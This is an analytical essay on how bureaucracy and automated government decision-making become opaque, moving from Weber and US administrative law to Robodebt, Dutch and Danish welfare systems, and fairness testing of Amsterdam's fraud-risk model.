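Max Weber thought that an absolute monarch was in some ways the most helpless ruler of all, because he gets information only from the bureaucracy. A constitutional king can also listen to public criticism of his officials. Weber's example is Frederick the Great of Prussia, who issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom. According to Weber, the officials ignored them as the passing ideas of a dilettante.

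Weber gives this example in a single sentence and offers no evidence of what the officials were thinking. Elsewhere in the chapter he suggests that officials from a powerful social class can also block a ruler's will, because the ruler needs their support and cannot risk dismissing them. If the Prussian officials sided with the landowners, Frederick may have understood what they were doing and still been unable to stop it. The example therefore shows that a ruler can lose control of an administration, but not that his ignorance was the cause.

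Weber describes how rulers tried to protect themselves with councils, in which a king listened to several experts and used each to keep the others in check. These councils were slow and tended to disappear once governments wanted quick, unified decisions. A modern minister who asks for a second opinion is using the same defence, which also takes time.

Officials could also widen the gap in knowledge by withholding what they knew. Weber accepted that diplomats and generals need some secrecy, but he thought bureaucracies extended it far beyond what their work required, to escape criticism. He called the "office secret" a specific invention of bureaucracy. In his account, officials fight a parliament's attempts to gather facts directly from the people concerned, because a poorly informed parliament is weak and depends on them.

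Secrecy and expertise call for different remedies. If officials are hiding a simple fact, such as who made a decision, publishing it solves the problem. But if the subject is technical, such as the chemistry of air pollution, a minister may have every document and still be unable to tell whether the officials are right.

Weber left open whether the power of bureaucracy was growing in modern states, noting that people can be indispensable and still powerless, as slaves were in economies that depended on their labour. He also thought that private businesses knew their own fields better than the officials who regulated them. A company that miscalculates loses money and may go under, while a mistake in official statistics has no direct economic consequences for the official responsible. An agency can therefore be opaque to the public but fairly easy for the companies it regulates to understand.

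### How safeguards pile up

In the United States, many of the procedures that now make government hard to follow were introduced to make it accountable. Caputo traces them to 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the railways. He calls the underlying problem the "capability-accountability trap". A government needs experts to deal with complicated technology, but the more it relies on them, the harder it becomes for courts, legislators and voters to judge whether the experts are serving the public. A simpler government would be easier to supervise but might be unable to regulate the railways.

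Caputo finds that American law has responded to this problem three times, each time with the same tools. Congress and the courts divide authority so that it is clear who decides what. They require agencies to give reasons and keep a record that a court can review, and they force the disclosure of information. Caputo calls each arrangement a "settlement".

The railway settlement took shape between 1897 and 1920. Track in operation had grown from 9,000 miles in 1850 to 166,000 in 1890, and state legislatures and courts could not work out what a "just and reasonable" rate for a particular railway would be. The new commission tried to set rates itself, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1897 that Congress had not explicitly given it that power. Congress granted it in laws passed in 1906 and 1910. In a 1913 case, the Court left the commission's conclusions alone but checked whether it had enough evidence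 and had followed a fair procedure. Judges could now supervise specialists without repeating their work by making sure that the commission gave reasons, even though they still could not tell whether those reasons were good.

The Great Depression led the federal government to create more than twenty agencies in 1933 and 1934 alone. The Social Security Administration used punch cards to register 26 million workers in four months. A farmer who objected to his crop quota now faced a statistical model of the whole sector, which he could hardly examine on his own. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 set standard procedures for making rules and deciding cases, and standards for courts to review them. Caputo argues that the act could not make mass administration understandable to the public and instead gave it procedural legitimacy.

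From the 1960s, Congress asked agencies to answer scientific questions, such as what concentration of lead endangers health. Agencies increasingly used computer models to answer them. The courts began to examine whether an agency had considered the relevant factors and the reasonable alternatives. In *Chevron*, a 1984 case about air pollution, the Supreme Court told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Justice John Paul Stevens reportedly said during deliberations that "when I get so confused, I go with the agency". Other measures from this period gave the public a right to request files and required agencies to publish environmental impact statements and to weigh costs against benefits.

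Each settlement left the earlier requirements in place. By 1985 a major environmental rule could require expert judgement, population statistics and computer modelling. The agency also had to invite public comments, build a record that would survive in court and submit its analysis to the White House budget office for review. Caputo calls the result "the Sedimentary State". He calls the delay, expense and defensive paperwork it creates the "scrutability tax", and notes that changing one number in the fine-particle standard took three years.

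The people who use these procedures most also change what agencies write. Companies that may sue over a rule send detailed comments challenging its assumptions. Agency lawyers give those comments priority, even over a million form letters from a public campaign, because the comments preview the arguments a court is likely to hear. When the agency drafts its answers, it puts surviving a lawsuit ahead of being clear to other readers. The answers have to cover every point a hostile lawyer might raise, so they become longer and less useful to almost everyone else.

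Complexity also acquires defenders. Caputo's example is tax filing, where companies whose business depends on complicated returns have lobbied against simpler systems.

Caputo aims to identify a pattern in this history rather than explain each event in full. He acknowledges that the railway commission grew out of decades of campaigning by farmers and that politics also shaped the later settlements. Another legal scholar, Jerry Mashaw, has argued that American administrative law is older than 1887. Caputo replies that the earlier forms were much narrower.

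The layering of requirements is well documented, since each one has a date and a legal source. It is harder to show how much damage the layers did. Caputo, for example, blames them for the internet's failure to transform government, but he also lists rigid purchasing rules, aversion to risk and inadequate budgets, and his history does not separate the effects of these from those of the layers.

The latest changes break the earlier pattern because they did not follow a surge in the government's abilities. In 2024 the Supreme Court withdrew the deference it had granted agencies in *Chevron*. In June 2026 it ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo interprets these rulings as an attempt to make government easier to understand by moving authority to courts and elected politicians, whom the public can identify. He agrees with the court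 that complexity has eroded accountability, but thinks its remedy makes government less able to deal with problems such as pandemics and climate change.

### Whether personal rule was easier to check

Defenders of bureaucracy can reply that critics who cite these cases are comparing it with an open government that never existed. Weber describes how people bought public offices in France and England, in some cases well into the nineteenth century. Under other arrangements, a tax collector owed his lord a fixed sum and kept the rest. A peasant who suspected he had paid too much could not ask for the public accounts, because the surplus was the collector's private income. Modern offices separate public money from the official's own, so an auditor can examine the public accounts.

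Rules and records also helped people against private power. In 1871 a speeding locomotive ran into a stationary passenger train at Revere, near Boston, and killed 29 people. Caputo recounts that an investigation found the railway company had "broken no existing law". The federal commission later made railways report in a uniform way, which produced the first truly national picture of how they operated. Farmers and merchants who shipped by rail may not have understood the commission's economics, but before it existed they had even less chance of finding out how a railway set its prices.

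This reply refutes the view that people could hold a lord or a railway baron to account more easily than an office with files. It does not show that an office remains easy to check as its files and procedures multiply, which is Caputo's concern. A file also protects people only if somebody with authority is willing to act on it. The man who appealed to the Romanian Supreme Court had a written guarantee of equal rights, but the judges ruled against him. In Paris, the trial of the actors was stopped because a few dossiers were missing, whereas a despot could have tried them without any papers. Other prisoners, whose files were complete, went to the scaffold within two days.

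## When rules are turned into software

A clerk like Labussière could delay a case, lose it, or apply a rule more gently than intended. Software that applies written conditions leaves officials much less room to do this. It also ought to be the easiest kind of automation to understand, because people write the conditions and anybody who obtains them can read them. Yet Australia's Robodebt scheme, which depended on simple arithmetic that was easy to check, ran for about four years before the government abandoned it as unlawful.

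### From a law to a program

Suppose a law grants a monthly payment to anyone "without sufficient income". A caseworker can try to apply that phrase to an individual applicant, but before a programmer can turn it into code, somebody must settle several questions that the law leaves open.

Somebody must decide whether income includes, for example, a loan from a sister or wages paid a month late. The decision becomes a condition in the program and applies to every claimant from then on. When the Netherlands automated its student grants, the designers had to interpret the rules on travel expenses. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, note that an administrative court did not accept the designers' interpretation.

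The program also needs data on income, which it can get only from records, and each type of record measures something slightly different. A payroll record leaves out cash work, a bank statement includes loans, and a tax record covers a year even though the payment covers a month. By choosing one of these, the designers change what "income" means in practice, although the wording of the law stays the same.

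Two records about the same person often differ slightly, so the software's designers must choose how large a mismatch has to be before the agency acts on it. The agency would send letters to people who had merely rounded their wages if the tolerance were $10, and would miss many real overpayments if it were $1,000. A parliament may debate the income limit for weeks without hearing about the tolerance, even though the tolerance could affect just as many people.

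A program also has a default, which is what it does when a field is empty or a claimant does not reply. It can pay, refuse or pass the case to a person. This choice determines who has to prove what. If the program refuses a claim when it gets no reply, the claimant carries the burden of proof, even if she has moved house and never received the question.

Somebody also writes the letter template, which controls how much of this the claimant learns. If the template has room only for the result, she will not find out which record the program used or what it assumed about her, although the agency could print both at almost no cost.

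A person who reads the law will not find these decisions there, though none of them has to be secret or improper. The people who make them may think they are carrying out policy rather than making it.

### From caseworkers to system designers

Officials who dealt with the public used to make many such decisions one case at a time. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called them street-level bureaucrats and argued that their routines and shortcuts effectively become the policy. Bovens and Zouridis describe what happened to these officials in two Dutch agencies.

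Officials at the student grants department once decided whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough to get a grant. They knew many of the students and sometimes phoned them to ask how they were getting on. They could also be arbitrary. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that he could pay for his own education.

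The department installed its first computers in the mid-1960s, to store information and print decisions. Officials had to sort decisions into standard categories so they could be printed from templates. These categories required standard assessments, which in turn required standard information from applicants. By the early 1980s an official could in practice only accept or reject the computer's proposed decision. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer produced the decision. A person assessed an application only if the student formally objected.

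Bovens and Zouridis call this stage a screen-level bureaucracy. In the next, a system-level bureaucracy, applicants enter their own data or the system fetches it from other agencies, and nobody handles routine cases. The most important staff are the people who design and connect the systems. Because they choose the definitions and the order of the steps, they now have the discretion (the freedom to choose between several lawful outcomes) that caseworkers once had. A student could argue with an official about her grant, but she will never meet the designer, whose choices affect every student. Bovens and Zouridis therefore see this mainly as a problem of political control. The designers are in effect drafting rules, and politicians did not openly debate whether the change at either Dutch agency was desirable.

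The other example, speeding fines, shows how software can also make a rule more rigid. Before 1990, if a driver convincingly showed that a traffic sign had been missing, the public prosecutor could reduce the fine. Under the new system, a camera recorded the number plate, a computer issued a fixed fine, and the law no longer allowed a reduction on this ground. At first, the collection agency did not print its telephone number on the notice.

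This account applies to large agencies that decide thousands of similar cases under laws with an "if this, then that" structure. Bovens and Zouridis do not extend it to teaching, nursing or policing.

### Robodebt

In May 2015 the Australian government adopted a package of welfare measures that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of the savings were to come from finding people who had underreported their income while receiving benefits. This part became known as Robodebt. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on it in July 2023, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of the report's overview.

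The Department of Human Services already compared what recipients had reported with what their employers had told the tax office. Before the new plan, officers investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches each year. They checked the files, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for details. The new plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, about fourteen times as many files per year, with as little human involvement as possible.

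The software sent the recipient a request to explain the mismatch online. If she did not respond, did not explain it, or agreed with the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period. For each fortnight in which the result exceeded what she could earn without losing benefit, the department assumed that it had overpaid her and demanded the excess back. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of the process as an extremely rigid "system of business rules". Despite the name Robodebt, it did not learn or predict anything.

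#### The averaging error

Suppose a man earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses his job, and claims benefit from January to June. His employer correctly reports A$26,000 for the financial year, which contains 26 fortnights.

| | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | Nothing |
| Earnings per fortnight after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
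| Benefit he received | None | Full |
| What the averaged record suggests | Nothing to recover | He concealed A$1,000 a fortnight |

He truthfully reported no income from January to June and was entitled to every payment. Suppose, using invented figures, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$150. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would have reduced each payment by A$425, so the false debt over 13 fortnights would be A$5,525. The scheme also added a 10% penalty, which brings the total to about A$6,078.

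The employer's total, the man's own reports and the division are all correct. The error comes from assuming that he earned the same amount every fortnight. Averaging also understates his earnings before January, but this does not help him, because he received no benefit then that the department could have increased.

The software spread earnings over whatever period the employer stated, so it would have got this case right if the employer had given July to December as the period of work. But employers did not have to be more precise than the financial year. Even with accurate dates, averaging fails for anyone whose hours vary. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* reports that Professor Peter Whiteford analysed departmental data and found that almost no recipient with earnings had a completely stable income.

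Australian law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so that people would get help when they had little or nothing. By late January 2017, according to its own figures, the department had used income averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

#### The burden of proof

Under the old procedure, an officer had to establish that a debt existed, but the new one required recipients to show that they did not owe the money, which sometimes meant documenting work from five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some recipients could not get replacements because their employers had gone out of business, and others did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

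Many recipients never saw the question because the department wrote to old postal addresses and to online accounts they had stopped checking. In its 2015 pilots, only about 40% made contact. Others logged on and confirmed the annual figure because it was right. Nobody had warned them that the software would average it and produce a debt.

Staff who designed the letters left out the compliance division's phone number so that people would have to respond online. The debt notices did not explain the calculation. A person who wanted to dispute a debt therefore had to work out that the department had divided her pay by the number of fortnights, then find payslips to disprove a figure she had never seen.

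In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week. By Christmas the newspapers were reporting many debts that were demonstrably wrong, and some people had first heard of their debts from a debt collector. The commission received evidence that several people died by suicide after the department had raised debts against them.

#### The warnings

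Officials, lawyers and outsiders identified the problem repeatedly, beginning before the scheme existed:

| When | Who raised the problem | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers and policy staff at the Department of Social Services, who advised that averaging might not comply with the law | The proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging |
| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service, which wrote to the minister about inaccurate debts | Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics in the media |
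| During the scheme | Members of the appeals tribunal, who set aside debts that rested on averaging alone | The department corrected those cases and otherwise ignored the rulings |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm, in a draft advice that averaging was not permissible | The department responsible never had the draft finalised |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors handling a court case | The department recalculated that debt and sought the Solicitor-General's opinion |
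| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General | In November the minister ended debts based solely on averaging |

The department's own pilot was another warning. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the commission concluded from the pilot's results that 60% of the planned reviews could be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate. A whistleblower reported in January 2017 that officers were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence that recipients or employers had already supplied.

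The best chance to stop the scheme came that year, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, examined it. The Ombudsman's April 2017 report concluded that the business rules accurately captured the requirements of the law, and ministers cited it for the next two years as proof that the scheme was lawful. But officials had at first withheld the 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman. When pressed, they handed it over and falsely said that the department had since changed the process to deal with the lawyers' concerns.

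The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the royal commission. It found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading colleagues preparing the cabinet submission in 2015 and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four. The anti-corruption commission made these findings on the balance of probabilities and judged that it did not have enough admissible evidence for a criminal case.

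Software accounts for only part of the secrecy around Robodebt. Officials hid the legal advice, much as Weber would have expected, and the tribunal's first-level decisions were unpublished, so a successful appeal could not help later appellants. Automation let the department repeat the same unlawful calculation hundreds of thousands of times before anyone outside could stop it.

#### The money

In 2020 the government announced that it would refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people, and it wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. It also settled a class action for A$112 million, including legal costs, and the Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

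The claimants appealed after the royal commission uncovered new evidence, and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) puts the total at A$548.5 million, including legal and administrative costs. The court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026, and about 125,000 registered claimants will share the compensation, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

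TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* puts the government's total cost for repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion. The two settlements account for about A$660 million of this, so most of the rest is presumably refunded or cancelled debts, which the government had no lawful basis to claim in the way it did.

### Michigan, eCAT and the South African grant

Michigan's unemployment agency had already made a similar mistake. From October 2013 its software, MiDAS, looked for mismatches between the records of employers and claimants and sent the claimants a questionnaire. If a claimant did not answer in time, the software could find her guilty of fraud. The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without any human involvement and concluded that 93% of them were wrong, though this is not the error rate for all of the system's decisions. MiDAS went further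 than Robodebt by making findings of fraud, which requires intent. Neither a mismatch nor an unanswered questionnaire is good evidence of that.

Software can also shape a decision that a person still makes. In the United States, examiners who make the initial decision on a disability claim must use the Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, or eCAT. A regulation sets out five steps for these decisions. eCAT takes the examiner through them on a series of screens and then generates the official explanation, which judges read if the claimant appeals.

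*When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) argues that turning rules into software can remove lawful lines of reasoning from the record. If the software's screens offer no practical way to make a certain argument, the examiner will probably leave it out. A judge will then see an explanation that looks complete, with no sign that the software contributed to the omission.

Talbert's main evidence is a change to eCAT that stopped examiners from "inadvertently" using one rule to decide a claim. The agency changed the software and left the regulation as it was. This shows that an agency can alter how a rule works in every case by changing a setting. It doesn't show wrongdoing, since "inadvertently" suggests that the agency was correcting a common mistake. A stronger example is the risk assessment software that US immigration officials use when deciding whom to detain. Immigration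 and Customs Enforcement removed "release" from the software's possible recommendations, and Talbert cites a study estimating that this halved releases.

In South Africa, the problem was the choice of data. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month (about US$23) to people with no income and no other grant. Under regulations from April 2022, people could apply only online, and the agency checked their income automatically against bank accounts and government databases. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains on allAfrica that any bank deposit could count as income, even a loan or money held for somebody else. Some of the databases were also out of date and probably listed unemployed people as having jobs.

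The number of grant recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. Gaffley attributes this to the new application process, but it is not clear from the totals how many of those who lost the grant still qualified. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. The government took the case to the Supreme Court of Appeal, where it was still pending in August 2026.

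### What an authority needs in order to explain a decision

Robodebt and the South African grant both went to court, so they are a poor guide to how automated offices work on an ordinary day. *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy* (Roehl and Crompvoets, 2025) looks at four Danish systems in more normal conditions. The systems handled illness benefits, support for people returning to work after a long illness, farm subsidies and property valuations for tax. In three of the four, software made 70 to 80% of the decisions without human involvement. The study draws on 60 interviews with managers, specialists and caseworkers, internal documents, and days spent watching staff at their screens.

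The software usually produced formally complete reasons, which is more than many human offices manage. But farmers often received 10 to 15 pages of detailed text and maps, which Roehl and Crompvoets consider practically incomprehensible to the average recipient. (They did not interview farmers, so this is their own judgement.)

The tax authorities handled a harder problem better. Their valuations use more than 100 data points and a statistical model that compares each property with 15 others nearby. The letter shows the owner the most important differences from those properties and gives a website for the rest. A head of department said that the authorities could have achieved higher quality with more aggressive methods, but chose this method because they could explain it to citizens.

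Roehl and Crompvoets conclude that an authority must be able to turn complicated data into accurate, understandable reasons. It should also tell people what to expect before it decides. The farm agency does this with a phone app that marks each field green, yellow or red according to whether satellite images match the farmer's claim, so that the farmer can send in further evidence. Under Robodebt, by contrast, many people first learned how the department saw their case when it demanded money.

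An authority also needs staff who understand both the software and the lives of the people it affects. In one municipality, an experienced caseworker warned vulnerable clients about the cold, automatic messages they would receive. She thought some colleagues did the same, but they never really discussed it with their manager.

Managers must be able to check the quality of decisions as well as count them. The software automatically gave them the number of cases each unit had processed, but no information on whether the decisions were right. One head of department, unsure how to oversee decisions that no human had made, asked the researchers, "Do you [actually] have to?" Neither the municipalities nor their supplier seemed to have considered that someone should regularly check finished decisions on illness benefits.

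The hardest requirement is to keep track of small changes elsewhere. The illness benefits software relies on salary data from the tax authorities, who assign each payment a category and sometimes change these categories without clear warning. The software's data is then missing or faulty, and it may make a wrong decision even though its own rules have not changed. The municipality is legally responsible for that decision but may not know that anything has changed.

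Denmark is a wealthy country with long experience of digital government, and the authorities in the study had agreed to give a researcher access. Offices with less money or less willingness to be studied probably do worse.

### Readable rules and consistent decisions

Averaging is simple enough that the Australian Council of Social Service could explain what was wrong with it three months after Robodebt's full launch. A statistical score would have given outsiders much less to examine. But the rule was still opaque to people who didn't know about it. Recipients got notices that showed no calculation, and cabinet got a proposal that left averaging out. The Ombudsman had the rules, but also received a false account of the legal advice.

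For a claimant whose case fits the categories, consistent software may well be fairer than an official with prejudices or a bad temper. Its decisions don't depend on an official's opinion about whether girls can sew, or on who was seen arriving by car. Bovens and Zouridis cite research on comparable agencies in which the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when software fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the software gave only partial support and officials relied on it too heavily.

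Software that applies a rule consistently also repeats any mistake made in coding it. If one of a hundred caseworkers misreads a rule, about 1% of claimants suffer, but if a software designer misreads it, the mistake can affect every claimant to whom the rule applies. However, an auditor only has to find the designer's mistake once to correct it everywhere, whereas a hundred caseworkers may be making a hundred different mistakes.

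Bovens and Zouridis proposed in 2002 that agencies put their decision trees and checklists online, and that officials be able to depart from the software's result when it is plainly unjust. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) likewise recommended plain-language explanations, a clear path to review, and access for independent experts to the business rules and algorithms. The government accepted all the recommendations at least in principle, according to Services Australia, the agency that replaced the Department of Human Services. Yet according to an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026), human assessors cannot override the result of newer Australian assessment software, and even a tribunal can only order a fresh assessment using the same software.

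Publishing the rules would probably have exposed Robodebt much sooner, since anyone with irregular work could have seen how averaging would affect them. It would help less with the Danish illness benefits, where another agency's new salary category caused the errors, which could happen even if the published rules were correct.

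## When a statistical model scores the case

Robodebt's critics could point to the mistake in its averaging rule because people had written that rule down. With a learned model, software fits the rule to past cases instead of a person writing it. Benefit agencies have used such models to choose whom to investigate, which happens before anyone decides whether a claim is valid.

### From old files to a risk score

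From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch benefits office, part of the national tax authority, used a machine-learning model to pick out childcare and rent benefit claims that might contain errors. A letter from the finance ministry to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), explains how the model worked.

Staff began with old claims that caseworkers had checked by hand, each labelled correct or incorrect according to the result. The model could learn about errors only from these labels, including any mistakes in them. The ministry admits that the office sometimes wrongly cut a benefit because it had failed to record a parent's documents properly. Such a claim would presumably have been labelled incorrect.

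Staff then chose the features, or "indicators", on which to compare the claims, including income, the number of children, and the distance between home and childcare. The software looked for differences between the correct and incorrect claims and gave each indicator a weight, a step called fitting. For example, if claims with childcare more than 10 kilometres away contained errors more often, that distance would raise the score. Claims from parents who paid only a small contribution themselves often contained errors, so a small contribution could raise the score a lot.

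Every month, before payments went out, the software scored each pending claim between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2. The highest-scoring claims went to caseworkers. The cut-off depended on how many caseworkers were available, so a claim that went through in a busy month might have been held back in a quiet one.

The caseworkers saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection. This may have stopped them from prejudging a claim, but it also meant that they could not tell a parent why the office had picked her case. The results of the caseworkers' checks became new examples for the model, and its weights changed over time. The office also checked some claims at random. Without random checks, a model gets new examples only of the kinds of people it already rates as risky.

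### Two traits and no broken rule

Suppose a much smaller model uses only two traits. Let *a* be 1 if the childcare is more than 10 kilometres from home and 0 otherwise, and let *b* be 1 if the parent has no partner and 0 otherwise. With invented weights, the fitted formula is:

log-odds = −3 + 0.8*a* + 1.2*b*

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the estimated probability that the claim contains an error. Solving for *p* gives *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)). Statisticians call this method logistic regression.

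| Parent | Log-odds | Estimated chance of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Neither trait | −3.0 | 5% |
| Distant childcare only | −2.2 | 10% |
| No partner only | −1.8 | 14% |
| Both traits | −1.0 | 27% |

If the agency investigates everyone above 25%, it will investigate only parents with both traits. If a parent asks why she was selected, the agency could truthfully say it was because her childcare is far away, since she would otherwise have scored 14%. It could just as truthfully say it was because she has no partner, since with one she would have scored 10%. Neither trait breaks a rule, and if the model is accurate, 73 out of 100 parents like her have made no error.

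She can correct the agency if it has the wrong address for her childcare. But she can't argue that she meets the condition, as the woman in the refuge could, because there is no condition to meet. To dispute the 0.8, she would need data on thousands of other people's claims. If the agency loses caseworkers and so raises the threshold to 30%, it will leave her alone, although nothing about her has changed.

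When a model uses dozens of indicators, its selection of a person may not depend on any single trait. The Ministerie van Financiën's letter *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) compares everyone receiving the benefits with the people whom the model selected and caseworkers then checked. The selected group differed on many indicators at once, so a different score on one of them would probably not have moved a person out of the highest risk group.

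### Secrecy, skill and scale

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguishes three sources of opacity in machine learning. The owner may keep the model secret, people may lack the technical skill to read it, or the model may work on such a scale that even an expert with full access cannot follow how it reaches a result.

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman begins *The Problem of Opacity* (2020) with a case of secrecy. A Wisconsin judge sentenced a defendant after considering his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Although the company treated its method as a trade secret, the state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016. Publishing the formula would have let a statistician understand how the score was calculated, but a defendant unfamiliar with log-odds would still have needed help. If a model is opaque because of its scale,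 publishing it would not be enough even for a statistician to understand it.

Rystrøm and colleagues distinguish two of the classes in their typology by scale. In a "glass-box" system, experts can inspect what the model has learned. Their example is the Allegheny County child-welfare score, which comes from a logistic regression fitted to historical records. An auditor can read its weights, much like the 0.8 and 1.2 above. A "black-box" system, such as a deep neural network, is hard even for experts to inspect. Amazon trained one on ten years of job applications, and it marked down CVs that mentioned women's colleges or sports. Engineers had no single rule they could delete to fix this. Auditors have to test such systems from outside, for example by submitting two CVs that differ in one detail.

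The boundary between readable and opaque models is not sharp, since a regression with thousands of variables can also be too complex for a person to follow. Simpler models are also not always fairer. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that a simple model may reach acceptable accuracy by fitting the majority well and smaller groups badly. This gives agencies a defensible reason to choose a model that is harder to understand.

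### What the model did in the Dutch childcare scandal

The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Between 2004 and 2019, it stopped their benefits and made them repay everything they had ever received, sometimes because of tiny mistakes, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

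The risk model cannot fully explain the false accusations against parents, because the repayment demands began about nine years before the model came into use. Journalists often attribute the accusations to the algorithm. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), for example, presents the false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents as a result of the model.

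From 2014 to 2019, caseworkers checked about 79,000 people whom the model had selected, counting both childcare and rent benefits. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented among those selected.

Some of this came from the model's design. Staff had included an indicator for Dutch nationality, partly because of a recent fraud case known as the "Bulgarian fraud" and partly because they had found more errors in claims from foreigners. The deputy ombudsman questioned the indicator in 2013. Its weight shrank as the model received more examples of correct claims from people without Dutch nationality, and the office dropped it from the childcare model in October 2018. In 2020 the data protection authority ruled its use unlawful and discriminatory. Another indicator measured the age of a person's citizen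 service number, to show how long they had been in the country. The ministry did not draw parliament's attention to this indicator's link with nationality until 2022.

Being selected was itself harmful, because the office withheld payment until a caseworker had finished reviewing the claim. Parents with new claims sometimes waited several months for their money.

But caseworkers, not the model, ordered parents to repay. "They were not automated decisions," according to testimony quoted in NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023). Until the end of 2019, caseworkers applied the law strictly. They could stop a childcare benefit and claim it back because some information was missing or because a parent had not paid a small part of her own contribution. Under a milder law, a family selected by the model might have received a letter asking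 for the missing receipt. If families had been chosen at random, applying the law this strictly would still have ruined people, though different ones.

Parliament's inquiries also looked well beyond the software. The Associated Press reported that the first, in December 2020, found violations of fundamental principles of the rule of law and noted that an innocent administrative error could set off a fraud investigation. According to the Dutch House of Representatives (2024), a later committee concluded that all three branches of government, including the courts, had been blind to their unjust treatment of citizens.

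It is harder to say how much the model added to the damage. In April 2022 the ministry had yet to compare the people the model had selected with those who had applied for compensation. It also did not know everyone who had received the scores. In December 2021 it told parliament that a group of fraud investigations had not used the model, but four months later it admitted that investigators could have received the scores. Officials had also used the scores in work on terrorist financing. The ministry ordered outside research to find out who else had received them and what had happened to the people concerned.

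### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam's city government knew about the scandal while it was developing its own model, Smart Check, to decide which welfare applications deserved investigation. It consulted outside experts, tested the model for bias, and gave journalists the code and documents they asked for. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the newsroom's own tests of the model. The city ran some of these tests for the newsroom because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records.

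Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets and number of previous addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. Its method, an explainable boosting machine, lets people see how much each feature contributes to a score. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and set the threshold for flagging an application at 0.56. An enforcement officer would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, and other staff would carry out any investigation and make the decision.

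To test whether the model was fair, the city had to decide what fairness meant. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
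| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. The figures imply that the city's investigators had considered about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data worth investigating, and 47% of the Dutch. When these rates differ, reducing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. The model's formula cannot show which gap matters most, or whether the difference in rates comes from the applications or from the investigators' judgement.

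Investigators could demand bank statements and visit people at home, and the city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. To correct the bias, it changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases of people with non-Western nationalities counted for less if investigators had found a problem and for more if they had not, and the city did the opposite for Western nationalities. On the test data, this removed almost all of the gap.

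In 2023 the city tried the new version on nearly 1,600 real applications. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, whereas the original had wrongly flagged men and non-Dutch applicants more often. The new version also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with problems. The city ended the project that November, after spending an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for a consulting firm.

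Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which would explain the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases were "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Chance may have played a part, since a pilot of this size would contain few wrongly flagged people in each group.

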